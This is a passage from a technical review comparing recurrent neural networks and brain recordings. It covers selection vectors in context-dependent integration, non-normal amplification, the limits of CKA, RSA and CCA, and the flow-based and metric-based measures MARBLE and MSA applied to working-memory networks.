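where $w$ is the direction of motion at $y$ and $C$ sets the weight of direction. They introduced it to deal with flattened loops. If an ellipse is 2 units long and 0.2 wide, growing balls fill its hole at a radius of 0.1, and a sparse sample may miss the hole altogether. But the state moves in opposite directions on the two long sides, so under the new distance they are at least $2C$ apart and the loop stays open.

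The scaling discards speed, so fast and slow motion around a circle look the same, and a resting state has no direction to attach. The method can therefore distinguish a state that circles from one that rests, but not a state that circles by itself from one that circles under constant drive.

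## Context and gain: differences that the states barely show

In the coupled ring, every turning signal moved the bump, but other tasks require a network to ignore an input that mattered a moment ago. One is context-dependent integration, the running-total task of the 2019 study, in which a cue indicates which of two streams to add up. Valerio Mante and colleagues gave monkeys such a task in 2013, using moving coloured dots. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a version for rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. A rat hears 40 short tones a second for 1.3 seconds, each from the left or the right and either high or low. In one context it has to turn towards the side that played more tones. In the other it has to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low, so the same sounds can require opposite choices.

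### Where activity goes and which inputs count

Suppose a linear network $x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$ stores a running total. Its matrix $A$ then has an eigenvalue of 1, with a right eigenvector $r$ and a left eigenvector $\ell$:

$$A r = r, \qquad \ell^\top A = \ell^\top, \qquad \ell^\top r = 1.$$

The last equation only fixes their scale. If all the other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, a disturbance $d$ eventually leaves

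$$A^t d \;\to\; (\ell^\top d)\, r.$$

The right eigenvector therefore gives the direction of the line attractor, while the left eigenvector determines how much of a disturbance remains in the total, as in the integration networks of the 2019 study. The left eigenvector is known as the selection vector in work on context-dependent integration. The two eigenvectors point in the same direction if $A$ is symmetric, but in general they differ.

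Recorded states reveal $r$ far better than $\ell$. Activity builds up along $r$, so this direction usually carries a lot of variance and remains visible after averaging over trials. To find $\ell$, we have to compare how much different disturbances persist, and a recording contains only the disturbances that happened to occur.

Two small networks show the problem. In the direct network, the input lands on the line attractor. In the relay network, it lands beside the line and moves onto it one step later:

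$$A_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_{\text{direct}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{relay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_{\text{relay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both networks have $r = (1, 0)$, but $\ell$ is $(1, 0)$ in the direct network and $(1, 1)$ in the relay network. After a pulse of size 1, the direct network is at (1, 0) and stays there. The relay network is at (0, 1) for one step, then moves to (1, 0) and stays there. Linear CKA between the networks is 0.95 if we record 20 steps after pulses of +1 and −1, and 0.99 if we record 100 steps.

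Now we displace the resting state by $e$ along the second axis. The direct network returns to its resting state, while the relay network moves $e$ along the line and keeps that error permanently. If such disturbances are common, the relay network will make more mistakes, even though the two networks respond to their usual input in almost the same way.

The difference can also disappear from the recordings entirely. If we give the relay network's matrix the direct network's input, the state goes straight to (1, 0) and never moves along the second axis. This network's noiseless recordings are identical to the direct network's, so neither CKA nor DSA could distinguish the two, but this network still stores the displacement.

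Conjugacy does not capture this difference either if we leave out the input. The relabelling $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1 + x_2,\, x_2)$ turns the relay network's rule into the direct network's. But it also turns the relay network's input direction (0, 1) into (1, 1), while the direct network's is (1, 0). To compare what the two networks integrate, we therefore have to apply the relabelling to the input directions as well and check that they match.

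### Three ways to select the evidence

Let $i$ be the displacement that one tone causes, and $s$ the selection vector. The tone then shifts the total by $s \cdot i$. For a network to solve the task, this product has to be larger when the tone is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Pagan and colleagues split the difference between the two contexts into two terms:

$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = \bar s\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar i.$$

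A bar means the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ means the relevant context minus the irrelevant one. The first term is input modulation and the second is selection-vector modulation. Input modulation has a direct part, where $\Delta i$ lies along the line attractor, and an indirect part, where it is at right angles to the line.

The table gives an example of each mechanism in a three-dimensional network whose line attractor lies along the first axis. In every row, a tone shifts the total by 1 when relevant and by 0 when irrelevant.

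| Mechanism | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | Input vector, relevant / irrelevant | Shift along the line right after the tone, relevant / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) / (0, 1, 0) | 0 / 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) / (0, 0, 1) | 0 / 0 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0, 0) / (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) / (0, 0, 1) | 1 / 0 |

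The irrelevant tone still moves the state in all three rows, but away from the line. Mante and colleagues found that irrelevant evidence was clearly visible in recordings from the monkeys' frontal cortex, which suggested that the brain does not filter it out beforehand. They proposed selection-vector modulation instead, because their trained networks used it. But an input can remain visible even when the part of it that affects the total changes.

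Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task, and most of them ended up close to pure selection-vector modulation. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) similarly found that the selection vector in a trained network was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant input. Pagan and colleagues then built networks with other mixtures of the three mechanisms. They averaged the trials and projected the trajectories onto one axis for the choice and one for each kind of evidence. The projected trajectories looked much the same for every mixture, and all resembled the recordings from rats and monkeys. The trained networks had covered only a small part of the range of solutions that fit these data.

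### The label depends on the variables

Whether a network changes its inputs or its recurrence also depends on how we write its state. We can describe a unit by its net input or by its output, which is the net input passed through a nonlinear function. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, derive how the two descriptions are related near a fixed point. Write $z$ for small deviations in the net inputs, $y$ for those in the outputs, $W$ for the recurrent weights and $u$ for the external input. Let the diagonal matrix $D$ contain the slope of each unit's nonlinear function at the fixed point. Then $y = Dz$, and

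$$z(t+1) = WD\,z(t) + u(t), \qquad y(t+1) = DW\,y(t) + D\,u(t).$$

The context cue changes the fixed point and therefore $D$. The input term is always $u$ in the equation for $z$, so input modulation cannot appear there, but it is $Du$ in the equation for $y$ and can change with the context. The selection vectors are related by $s_z = D s_y$, so a pulse has the same final effect in both descriptions, since $s_z\cdot u = s_y\cdot Du$. If $s_y$ stays the same while $D$ changes, the change is pure input modulation when described in terms of the network's outputs $y$, and pure selection-vector modulation when described in terms of its net inputs $z$.

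Mante and colleagues analyzed net inputs, so they could not have found input modulation. Pagan and colleagues analyzed outputs, which correspond to firing rates, and the trained networks still clustered near selection-vector modulation. The original conclusion about trained networks therefore still held, but comparisons between networks need to use the same variables for each network.

Connectivity also limits which mechanisms are possible. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) studied rank-one networks, whose recurrent weights have the form $W = mn^\top/N$, with $N$ the number of units. The recurrent input in these networks depends on the activity only through its projection onto a single fixed pattern $n$. Any left eigenvector of $DW$ with a nonzero eigenvalue must be proportional to $n$,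 so the selection vector cannot change direction. These networks solved the task by input modulation alone.

Zhang and colleagues also built a rank-three network in which the evidence drives an intermediate pattern of activity, which then drives the decision. Context changes only the second link, which produces pure selection-vector modulation. In the usual projection, this network's averaged trajectories were indistinguishable from those of the rank-one networks, although the two designs cannot use the same mechanism.

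### Responses to single tones in rats

The table suggests that the time course of the response to a tone can distinguish direct input modulation from the other two mechanisms. Under direct input modulation, relevant and irrelevant tones have different effects along the line immediately. Under the other two, the difference starts at zero and grows as the recurrent dynamics carry the state back to the line. Averaging over a whole stream of tones blurs this time course, but the timing of each tone in the rat experiment was known, so Pagan and colleagues could estimate the response to a single tone by regression.

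They recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. The direction that encoded the upcoming choice was almost the same in both contexts, differing by 1.6 degrees on average. They then subtracted each rat's response to irrelevant tones from its response to relevant ones and fitted a straight line to the difference over time. In the networks they had built, the slope of this line was a good predictor of the share of direct input modulation.

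The slopes varied widely between rats, although all the rats performed well. A rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for pitch, so a single animal may select the two kinds of evidence in different ways. Averaging across animals would hide this variation.

The rats' choices provided a separate test. If the effect of context develops slowly, tones just before the decision have no time to produce a difference, so context should change the weight of early tones more than that of late ones. If the effect is immediate, context should change both equally. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural slope using tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural slope using tones from the second half. Across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the two slopes had a correlation of −0.73, negative as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the neural slope measures something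 that affects decisions, although the 14 points come from only seven animals.

The method cannot separate selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation, because both start at zero. A recurrent change faster than the recordings' time resolution would also look like direct input modulation. So the experiment can show that two rats select evidence at different speeds, but not whether a slow rat changes its recurrence or its inputs.

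### Two explanations of the same monkey recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) asked in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* whether a closer fit to the monkey recordings could settle that question. They fitted linear networks with a recurrence matrix $A$ and an input matrix $B$, and also estimated the time course of the inputs from the data. In one model only $A$ could change with the context, and in another only $B$.

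The two models predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model in which neither matrix could change did substantially worse, and one in which both could change did no better than the first two. The fits captured 27% of the variance in the unsmoothed responses, and a more flexible model that did not assume linear dynamics captured very little more. The assumption of linearity is therefore unlikely to be the reason the fits could not distinguish between the two explanations.

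The second model needed only modest changes in input. In one monkey, the irrelevant input was 38% weaker than the relevant one for motion and 22% weaker for colour, and its direction shifted by 33 and 25 degrees respectively. These changes were enough to explain the whole effect of context on the choice signal, while the averaged trajectories still looked as if the inputs hardly changed.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues ran the same fits on a trained network whose inputs were fixed by design, so only the model with changing recurrence was right. Both models fitted equally well. The wrong model needed many more dimensions and very strong amplification, which might have raised suspicion, but neither fit to the monkey data had either feature.

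The researchers had to estimate the inputs from the same averages they were trying to explain, which left open the same freedom that Ostrow and colleagues had used to match the decision models. Few of the neurons had been recorded at the same time, so they could not use the variation between trials to narrow down the recurrence.

Disturbing the activity directly would be more informative. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated brief pushes along the first 20 principal components of the activity, several pushes grew before fading in the model with changing recurrence, but they only faded in the model with changing inputs. The model that could change both was in between. The difference was clearest in the size of the whole response and smaller along the choice axis, so an experiment would need to record more than the choice signal.

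### Small directions with large effects

Activity can grow in this way even when no eigenvalue is larger than 1, provided that the eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. Such a matrix is called non-normal. Suppose we strengthen the relay:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are still 1 and 0, but the selection vector is now (1, 5), so a displacement of 0.2 along the second axis becomes a shift of 1 along the line. If activity along the second axis is typically a fifth as large as along the first, it makes up about 4% of the variance, but a typical fluctuation along the second axis changes the total as much as a typical fluctuation along the line does.

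Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues found a similar arrangement in networks fitted to recordings from mice (*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, 2025). The mice heard a tone that signalled whether to lick left or right, and had to wait 1.2 seconds before responding. The researchers fitted the networks to the average activity of 7,884 neurons in a part of the motor cortex that holds the planned choice. Three of their main model's ten dimensions encoded the stimulus, the choice and the response. The other seven, the residual dimensions, carried little information about the task.

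Early in the delay, a push along the choice dimension mostly faded, and the network kept its original choice. A push along some of the residual dimensions reliably reversed the choice, although each of these dimensions accounted for only 1–4% of the variance. The network became more sensitive to pushes along the choice dimension later in the delay. Disturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most closely tied to an influential residual dimension also reversed the choice. These neurons fired at about 4 spikes per second, and their rates differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials. The most choice-selective neurons fired at about 14 spikes per second, and their rates differed by 15.

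Random pushes outside the ten dimensions had no effect on the choice, so a low share of the variance does not by itself make a direction important. The influential dimensions affected the choice because strong, asymmetric interactions amplified activity along them before the state settled into one of two attractors.

The same group also fitted one session trial by trial, giving each trial its own constant input to represent slow changes in the animal's state. Inputs with a larger residual part reliably turned correct choices into errors, while inputs along the coding dimensions alone did not.

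All these disturbances took place in the fitted networks. The main fits used trial averages, and the monkey study showed that fitting to such averages can leave the effect of disturbances undetermined. The results still agree with an earlier experiment that stimulated selected neurons in living mice, and they held across different starting points and both hemispheres. That makes them a plausible account of the mouse's cortex, but the ranking of individual dimensions still needs a direct test.

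### Why variance-weighted scores miss them

Linear CKA gives such directions very little weight because it multiplies similarities from both networks. Suppose two networks share one direction of activity with variance $v_1$, and each has a second direction with variance $v_2$ that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{v_1^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2}.$$

If the second direction has 4% of the variance, CKA is 0.998, even though the networks have nothing in common in that direction. With five unrelated directions of 4% each and the remaining 80% in a shared direction, CKA is still 0.988. The mismatch is much easier to see with angular Procrustes distance, which is 16 degrees in the first case and 37 degrees in the second, because it depends on the variances themselves instead of their squares.

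*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows the same contrast by gradually changing artificial data to make them more similar to a reference dataset. When the reference has one strong and one weak component, maximising angular Procrustes similarity recovers both, while maximising CKA recovers the weak one only much later. Artificial data can also reach a high CKA with neural recordings without encoding the task variables.

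RSA has a similar weakness. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) compared brain scans from two people and found that RSA was effectively insensitive to what the scans shared beyond the first ten principal components. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) points out that the strongest components can reflect changes common to all conditions, such as the passage of time within a trial. Two networks could therefore score as similar because their activity ramps up in the same way, even if they select evidence differently.

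CCA rescales every direction to the same variance, so its mean correlation in the example with one weak direction is 0.5. SVCCA gives the same result if it keeps the weak direction, but its usual 99% cutoff would drop a direction with less than 1% of the variance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes projection-weighted CCA as giving more weight to correlations along high-variance directions, which brings back part of the problem. How much a direction matters for the decision depends on the left eigenvectors, which none of these scores estimates.

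### When the input becomes weaker

Changing the strength of an input can also alter the flow field while leaving the shape almost the same. One example is a leaky unit $\dot x = -x + gu$ that starts at 0, where $g$ is the input gain. Doubling $g$ doubles every state on the trajectory, so CKA and CCA between the two recordings are 1. But if $u = 1$ and $g$ goes from 1 to 2, the resting point also moves from 1 to 2, and a state at 1 that used to stay still now moves upwards.

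In *MARBLE*, Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2025) tested a method for comparing local flow on a problem of this kind. They trained rank-two recurrent networks of 500 units on a delayed match-to-sample task. Each network received input in two half-second periods, separated by a delay of 0.5 to 3 seconds, and had to output 1 if a stimulus was present in both periods and −1 otherwise.

Training produced two types of solution. In solution I, separate groups of units specialised in each of two input channels, while in solution II the units responded to both. The two solutions had different arrangements of fixed points, and no continuous relabelling of states could map one onto the other. As a control, the researchers drew weights for new networks from the distribution they had fitted to solution I. These networks had the same arrangement of fixed points as solution I, but in differently oriented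 planes of their state spaces.

MARBLE starts from the recorded states and the direction and speed of motion at each of them. For each state, it summarises the local flow, meaning how the motion varies among neighbouring states, as a short vector. A small neural network learns these summaries by placing those of neighbouring states close together and those of randomly chosen states far apart. Each condition becomes a cloud of summary vectors, and the distance between two conditions is the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. To compare different networks, the method uses features that do not change when the local flow is rotated.

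The researchers varied the gain from 0 to 1 in 20 steps, with 200 trials at each step, and analysed periods with and without a stimulus separately. Within one network, the distances divided the gains into two groups. At the boundary between them, the flow field changed qualitatively and accuracy dropped from 1 to 0.5, which is chance. In the periods without a stimulus, where gain has no effect on the flow, the distances stayed close to zero.

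Across networks, MARBLE separated the two solutions, matched the control networks to each other and arranged the gains in order along a smooth curve. CCA also separated the solutions, which evidently differed by more than a linear map, but it showed no variation with gain. Part of the reason may be that CCA is unaffected by changes of scale, as the leaky unit suggests. Scaling cannot be the whole explanation because the trained networks are nonlinear, but their states stayed in the same plane as the gain changed.

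This result is weaker evidence against measures of shape in general, because ordinary Procrustes distance, for example, would have detected the change in the leaky unit. Whether CCA was wrong about the gain is also debatable. The recurrent weights were the same at every gain, so the conditions should count as matching if the goal is only to compare recurrence. But explaining why the network fails with weak input requires the flow field for each input, and the local comparison has a clear advantage there.

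MARBLE also depends on which states the recordings cover. It estimates the flow along the surface that those states form, so it cannot determine what happens when the network is pushed off that surface. The direct network and its counterpart with the relay matrix would produce the same local flow in noiseless trials, and only a push along the second axis would distinguish them.

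## Memories held still and memories that move

The networks in the gain experiment had to remember a stimulus for up to three seconds. A network can do this by keeping its state still, or by letting the state move, provided the readout can recover the value when it is time to respond.

### Three memories with the same readout

Suppose a pulse delivers a value $z$, either +1 or −1, and the network has to output $z$ ten steps later. Three simple networks can do this:

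- **Resting memory.** A single unit stays at $z$.
- **Cycling memory.** Two units follow $z(\cos 36°t,\ \sin 36°t)$, so the state goes round a circle once in ten steps. The two values are always half a turn apart, so the phase carries the value.
- **Transient memory.** Ten units form a chain, and each passes its activity to the next. Unit $t$ is at $z$ on step $t$ and silent otherwise.

At step 10, the resting unit, the first unit of the cycle and the last unit of the chain all equal $z$, so a fixed linear readout works for each network. Reading the cycle at step 5 gives the wrong sign, so the cycle needs a known delay or a second oscillation as a reference. The sum of the chain's units equals $z$ at every step up to step 10, but the value is then lost.

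Linear CKA over all ten steps is 0 between the resting and cycling memories, 0.32 between the resting memory and the chain, and 0.45 between the cycling memory and the chain. At step 10 alone, each network has two states, one for each value, and CKA is 1 for every pair of networks. A measure of shape can therefore separate these memories easily, but only if the samples cover the delay and the comparison pairs them by time. The networks also differ in their next-step rules. The resting network multiplies its state by 1, the cycling network rotates its state by 36 degrees, and the chain's matrix has only zero eigenvalues.

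Trained networks often combine these mechanisms. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found networks that stored the input in the amplitude of a transient oscillation. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) sorted trained networks by whether they ended at a fixed point or on a cycle, and by whether they rested at a fixed point during the delay. When a network held its memory at a fixed point, noise could push the state into the region that leads to the wrong fixed point. Networks that used a slow path towards a single fixed point could fail when noise pushed the state off the correct path.

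### Distance along a surface of states

When the stored value is continuous, the network states for its possible values form a curve or a surface. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare networks by intrinsic geometry, or distances along that curve or surface. CKA, RSA with Euclidean distances, and Procrustes distance depend on extrinsic geometry, or straight-line distances through state space.

The difference is easy to calculate for the rolled sheet mentioned earlier if we roll it into a tube. With coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, the flat and rolled surfaces are

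$$(k\pi x_1,\ x_2,\ 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\cos k\pi x_1,\ \sin k\pi x_1,\ x_2),$$

where $k$ is the number of turns. For one turn, two points half a turn apart are 3.14 apart along either sheet, but only 2 apart in a straight line once the sheet is rolled. The two outer edges are 6.28 apart along the sheet and touch in the tube. A version of Procrustes distance that allows rescaling and has a maximum of 1 gives

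$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{4}{k^2\pi^2 + 1}},$$

which is 0.79 for one turn and 0.99 for five.

To measure the intrinsic geometry, let $J$ be the Jacobian of the state with respect to the stored values. A small change $v$ in those values moves the state by $Jv$, and the squared length of this movement is $v^\top J^\top J\,v$. The matrix

$$G = J^\top J$$

is the pullback metric. It contains all the local lengths and angles on the surface. For both sheets it is the diagonal matrix with entries $k^2\pi^2$ and 1, so their intrinsic geometry is identical. Rotating the states by $Q$ does not change it either, because $(QJ)^\top QJ = J^\top J$.

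Metric similarity analysis (MSA), the measure that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose, compares the metrics $G$ and $G'$ of two networks at the same stored value. It solves

$$G v = \lambda\, G' v$$

and computes the spectral ratio distance

$$d = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

Each $\lambda$ is the squared length of a movement in the first network divided by the squared length of the corresponding movement in the second. If the second network triples one of two coordinates, the values of $\lambda$ are 1 and 1/9, and $d$ is 0.67. If it triples both, the values of $\lambda$ are equal and $d$ is 0. MSA averages $d$ over all stored values.

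MSA distinguishes changes that a nonlinear version of CKA can confuse. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel and dense samples depends on the two metrics only through determinants. A network that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in the other scores 0.8 against the original, and so does a network that doubles lengths in both directions. The MSA distance from the original is 0.75 in the first case and 0 in the second.

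Intrinsic geometry can also differ when the states are almost the same. Suppose we replace $x_2$ on a flat sheet with $x_2 + 0.01\sin(90x_2)$. No state moves by more than 0.01, so the Procrustes distance is close to zero. But the ripple stretches the sheet by up to a factor of 1.9 in some places and shrinks it to as little as a tenth of its length in others, so the MSA distance is about 0.46. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give a similar construction in which Procrustes distance approaches 0 while MSA approaches 1. They use it to argue for intrinsic geometry, but it is also a reason to interpret MSA with caution. If the network's noise is much larger than 0.01, the ripple makes no practical difference to what the network can store, but the MSA distance is still about 0.46.

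### Rich and lazy learning

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first tested MSA on networks without recurrence. Each network had 500 hidden units and sorted points on a two-dimensional sheet into classes by their angle from the centre. Small initial weights lead to rich learning, in which the hidden layer develops features suited to the task, while large ones lead to lazy learning, in which the layer stays close to its random starting point.

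Procrustes gave rich and lazy networks an almost perfect similarity score, but MSA scored them as much less similar than networks from the same regime with different random seeds. Most of the difference lay near the class boundaries, where the rich networks had stretched the sheet and drawn the points of each class together. The lazy networks kept the irregular geometry of their random weights.

MSA also showed a hierarchy of differences when the researchers varied the learning regime, the number of classes and the seed. The other measures gave much smaller differences, but the extrinsic measures Procrustes, RSA and kernel CKA ranked the comparisons in the same order as MSA. An analyst who compared a Procrustes score with the scores for different seeds, instead of treating any score near 1 as a match, might therefore have drawn the same conclusion.

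Two further experiments show that the method can be applied to large models, but not that its results there are correct. In an image classifier, the intrinsic geometry changed gradually from layer to layer. For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers replaced the pullback metric with the Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of generated images changes when the prompt changes slightly. This geometry changed during generation and with how strongly the prompt guided it.

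### Two angles held over a delay

The memory experiment used a task from *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025). A network receives two angles one after the other, waits for a variable delay and then reproduces both in order. Each pair of angles corresponds to a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), so the network's states during the delay also form a torus.

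Pellegrino and Chadwick tracked the metric over time in trained recurrent networks. The torus formed as the networks received the angles, and it stayed stable during the delay. When the networks had to respond, they compressed the torus along the angle they were not currently reporting. This changed the relative lengths on the surface, so the networks did more than rotate a rigid torus towards the readout.

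Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared vanilla recurrent networks with state-space models. The state-space models had two blocks. Each block updated its own state by a linear rule, and a nonlinear function passed the first block's activity to the second.

A linear rule cannot form a ring attractor. If $x$ and $y$ are resting states of $\dot x = Ax$, then $Ax = 0$ and $Ay = 0$, so

$$A(ax + by) = 0$$

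for any numbers $a$ and $b$. Every combination of resting states is therefore also a resting state. A ring of resting states must lie in a whole plane of them, and a state pushed off the ring within that plane stays where it lands. The same argument rules out a toroidal attractor. It also rules out an attracting cycle, because multiplying any trajectory by 2 gives another valid trajectory.

Two linked linear blocks have the same limitation as one. Once the input ends, the only bounded set that can attract all nearby states of the first block is the single point at zero. With the first block at zero, the second follows its own linear rule, so the same is true of it. The model can still hold two angles for a few seconds, either in a flat set of resting states or in activity that rotates or grows before it fades.

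The researchers first used MSA to compare each model with itself at different times. The recurrent network's geometry stayed similar throughout the delay, while the state-space model's geometry changed. They suggest the state-space model stores the angles in rotating activity whose interactions skew the torus, but they did not test this explanation directly.

To compare the two architectures, they added time as a third coordinate next to the two angles:

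$$J = \begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\partial x}{\partial\theta_1} & \dfrac{\partial x}{\partial\theta_2} & \dfrac{\partial x}{\partial t}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = J^\top J.$$

The last diagonal entry of $G$ is the squared speed of the state. The other entries in that row and column measure how much of the motion lies along the directions that encode the angles. The resulting distances depend on both shape and motion.

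| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| RSA | Separated trained recurrent networks from trained state-space models, but rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models |
| DSA | Responded more strongly to architecture, but rated untrained recurrent networks as most similar to trained state-space models |
| MSA | Grouped networks of the same architecture across seeds, and separated trained from untrained ones |

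As in the earlier case of trained and untrained integration networks, the RSA score did not indicate whether the state-space model had learned the task. The DSA result is harder to judge. Untrained recurrent networks with weak random weights and stable linear systems both lose information about their input as they relax to a single resting state. If the trained state-space models relied on fading activity, DSA may have grouped them with the untrained recurrent networks because their dynamics really were similar.

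MSA grouped the models most neatly, but the researchers had no independent label for each model's memory mechanism, so they judged the measures by whether similarity followed architecture and training. A stronger test would include two architectures known to store the angles in the same way, since a good measure of mechanism should rate them as similar despite their different architectures.

### What the metric needs and what it leaves out

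Pellegrino and Chadwick note that the time coordinate's entry in the metric falls to zero when a network settles at a fixed point. Two memories at rest then have no defined spectral ratio, because the ratio of their speeds is zero divided by zero. If two otherwise identical networks drift at speeds of 0.001 and 0.01, the spectral ratio distance between them is 0.9, even when both drifts are too slow to affect the response. Leaving out time avoids these problems, but the comparison then ignores motion.

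If time is left out, MSA also needs at least two stored variables. For a single angle, $G$ is one number, so there is only one $\lambda$ and the distance is always 0. All the bent rings in the earlier experiment would match, as would any other two networks that encode a heading.

MSA does not test for conjugacy either. The networks whose resting points form a square and a rectangle are conjugate, but if we treat the starting state as the stored value and leave out time, the MSA distance between them is 0.67 at every moment, because one network stretches a coordinate by a factor of three. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give a nonlinear example, the same oscillator on a flat plane and on a bowl-shaped surface. They consider sensitivity to such changes useful when a computation depends on transient activity, whereas conjugacy is more informative about attractors.

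Two networks can also match in MSA when their recurrence differs. The direct network and its counterpart with the relay matrix follow the same path for every input, so they have the same metric, but only one of them stores a push along the second axis.

The method requires the function that maps inputs to states, and its derivatives. With brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model, usually to densely sampled data. The model must match the slopes as well as the states, as the ripple example shows. Researchers also need to know which variables the inputs vary along. RSA and CKA don't require such a model and can work with far fewer samples.

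### Arithmetic with phases

Even networks trained on the same task can differ in whether their memories rest or move. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* trained 90 networks of 100 units to add three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. The numbers arrived as brief pulses at random times within a one-second trial. At the end, the network had to output +1 if the sum was divisible by three and −1 otherwise. The networks differed in their nonlinear function, time constant, noise level and random seed.

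Some networks learned a phase code. Their state moved round a cycle, and each number shifted the phase by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when its pulse arrived. In an ideal version, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 shift the phase by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The sum 1 + 2 + 0 then shifts it by a full turn, which has the same effect as no shift, while 1 + 1 + 0 leaves it 240 degrees ahead.

Other networks solved the task with fixed points. In one, the points formed a hexagon and the network's state moved clockwise from point to point. In two others, the points formed a grid and a line. Another network oscillated quickly, and its final states formed nine clusters instead of the phase code's three.

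The researchers compared all the networks with DSA and mapped the distances. The phase-code network occupied its own region of the map, which suggests that DSA can separate a cycling memory from resting ones. However, the researchers did not report how often each solution occurred or how reliably the distances identified it, and they did not run a measure of shape for comparison. The result of such a measure would have depended on which samples it used. In the ideal phase code, the final states form a triangle, as they do in a network with three resting points, so only samples from earlier in the trial would reveal the motion.

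*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) studies a task in which the memory is itself a rhythm, so the network's state has to keep changing. A pulse of 0.1 seconds selected one of four frequency bands, and the network had to keep its average activity oscillating in that band for several seconds. The 20 trained networks switched between rhythms by activating different units, shifting the average level of activity, or changing how the units' oscillations lined up. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs.

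### Delay length and the size of training steps

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) found that the training procedure influences whether a network uses a cycle. In their simplest task, a network had to stay silent for a set delay and then respond. Some networks passed through a region where the state moved very slowly, and others used a cycle. In both cases, units fired one after another during the trial. The researchers distinguished the two mechanisms in small networks by plotting the flow field, which does not depend on the path a trial follows.

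They explained the choice with two one-parameter models. In the first, the state obeys

$$\dot x = x^2 + r.$$

When $r$ is small and positive, there is no fixed point, but the state takes a time $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ to escape from near zero. In the second model, the state moves around a circle at $r$ turns per unit of time. The model is silent for the first half-turn, which lasts $1/(2r)$, and responds during the second.

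For a delay of 10, in units of the network's time constant, the slow region needs $r = 0.025$ and the cycle needs $r = 0.05$. For a delay of 100, they need 0.00025 and 0.005. The slow region therefore requires much finer tuning than the cycle as the delay grows. If a training step is too large, $r$ overshoots into a range where small changes do not affect the error, and learning stops.

When the response lasts as long as the delay $T$, the largest workable learning rates are

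$$\alpha_{\text{slow}} = \frac{3\pi^4}{32}\,T^{-4}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{24}\,T^{-2}.$$

The slow region and the cycle tolerate equally large training steps at a delay of about 15. The slow region tolerates larger steps at shorter delays, and the cycle does at longer ones.

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks, mostly to remember which of two cues they had received. Slow regions appeared at short delays and cycles became more common at longer ones, as the models predict. When the task also required the output to return to zero after the response, the networks learned cycles almost exclusively. A small change in the task can therefore reverse the conclusion about which kind of memory the networks tend to learn. The learning rate also affects which kind they learn, so a cycle in a trained network is weak evidence that a brain doing the task uses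 a cycle.

Cycles may have another advantage during training. Learning from an error at the end of a long delay requires tracing the error back to the input. If the network's state settles at a single fixed point, early differences fade, and so does the learning signal. A small shift in phase on a stable cycle neither grows nor fades. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* shows that cycles, and combinations of cycles that never exactly repeat, can therefore support learning over arbitrarily long delays. An exact continuous attractor can too, but it requires finely tuned weights.

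### The cost of activity and the cost of noise

The preference for resting states also depends on whether the network has to limit its weights or its activity. Qian and Pehlevan found that keeping weights small favours persistent activity, while keeping activity low favours an amplifying chain. Their analysis also describes the trade-off involved in reducing activity.

Let $x(t)$ be the activity after a unit input, and let $q(t)$ be the sensitivity of the final output to a small push at time $t$. In a linear network that reproduces its input correctly after a delay $\tau$, the product $q(t)^\top x(t)$ equals 1 throughout the delay. Low activity therefore requires high sensitivity. Write $E_x$ for the total squared activity and $E_q$ for the total squared sensitivity, which is proportional to the variance that noise adds to the output. Integrating over the delay gives

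$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2.$$

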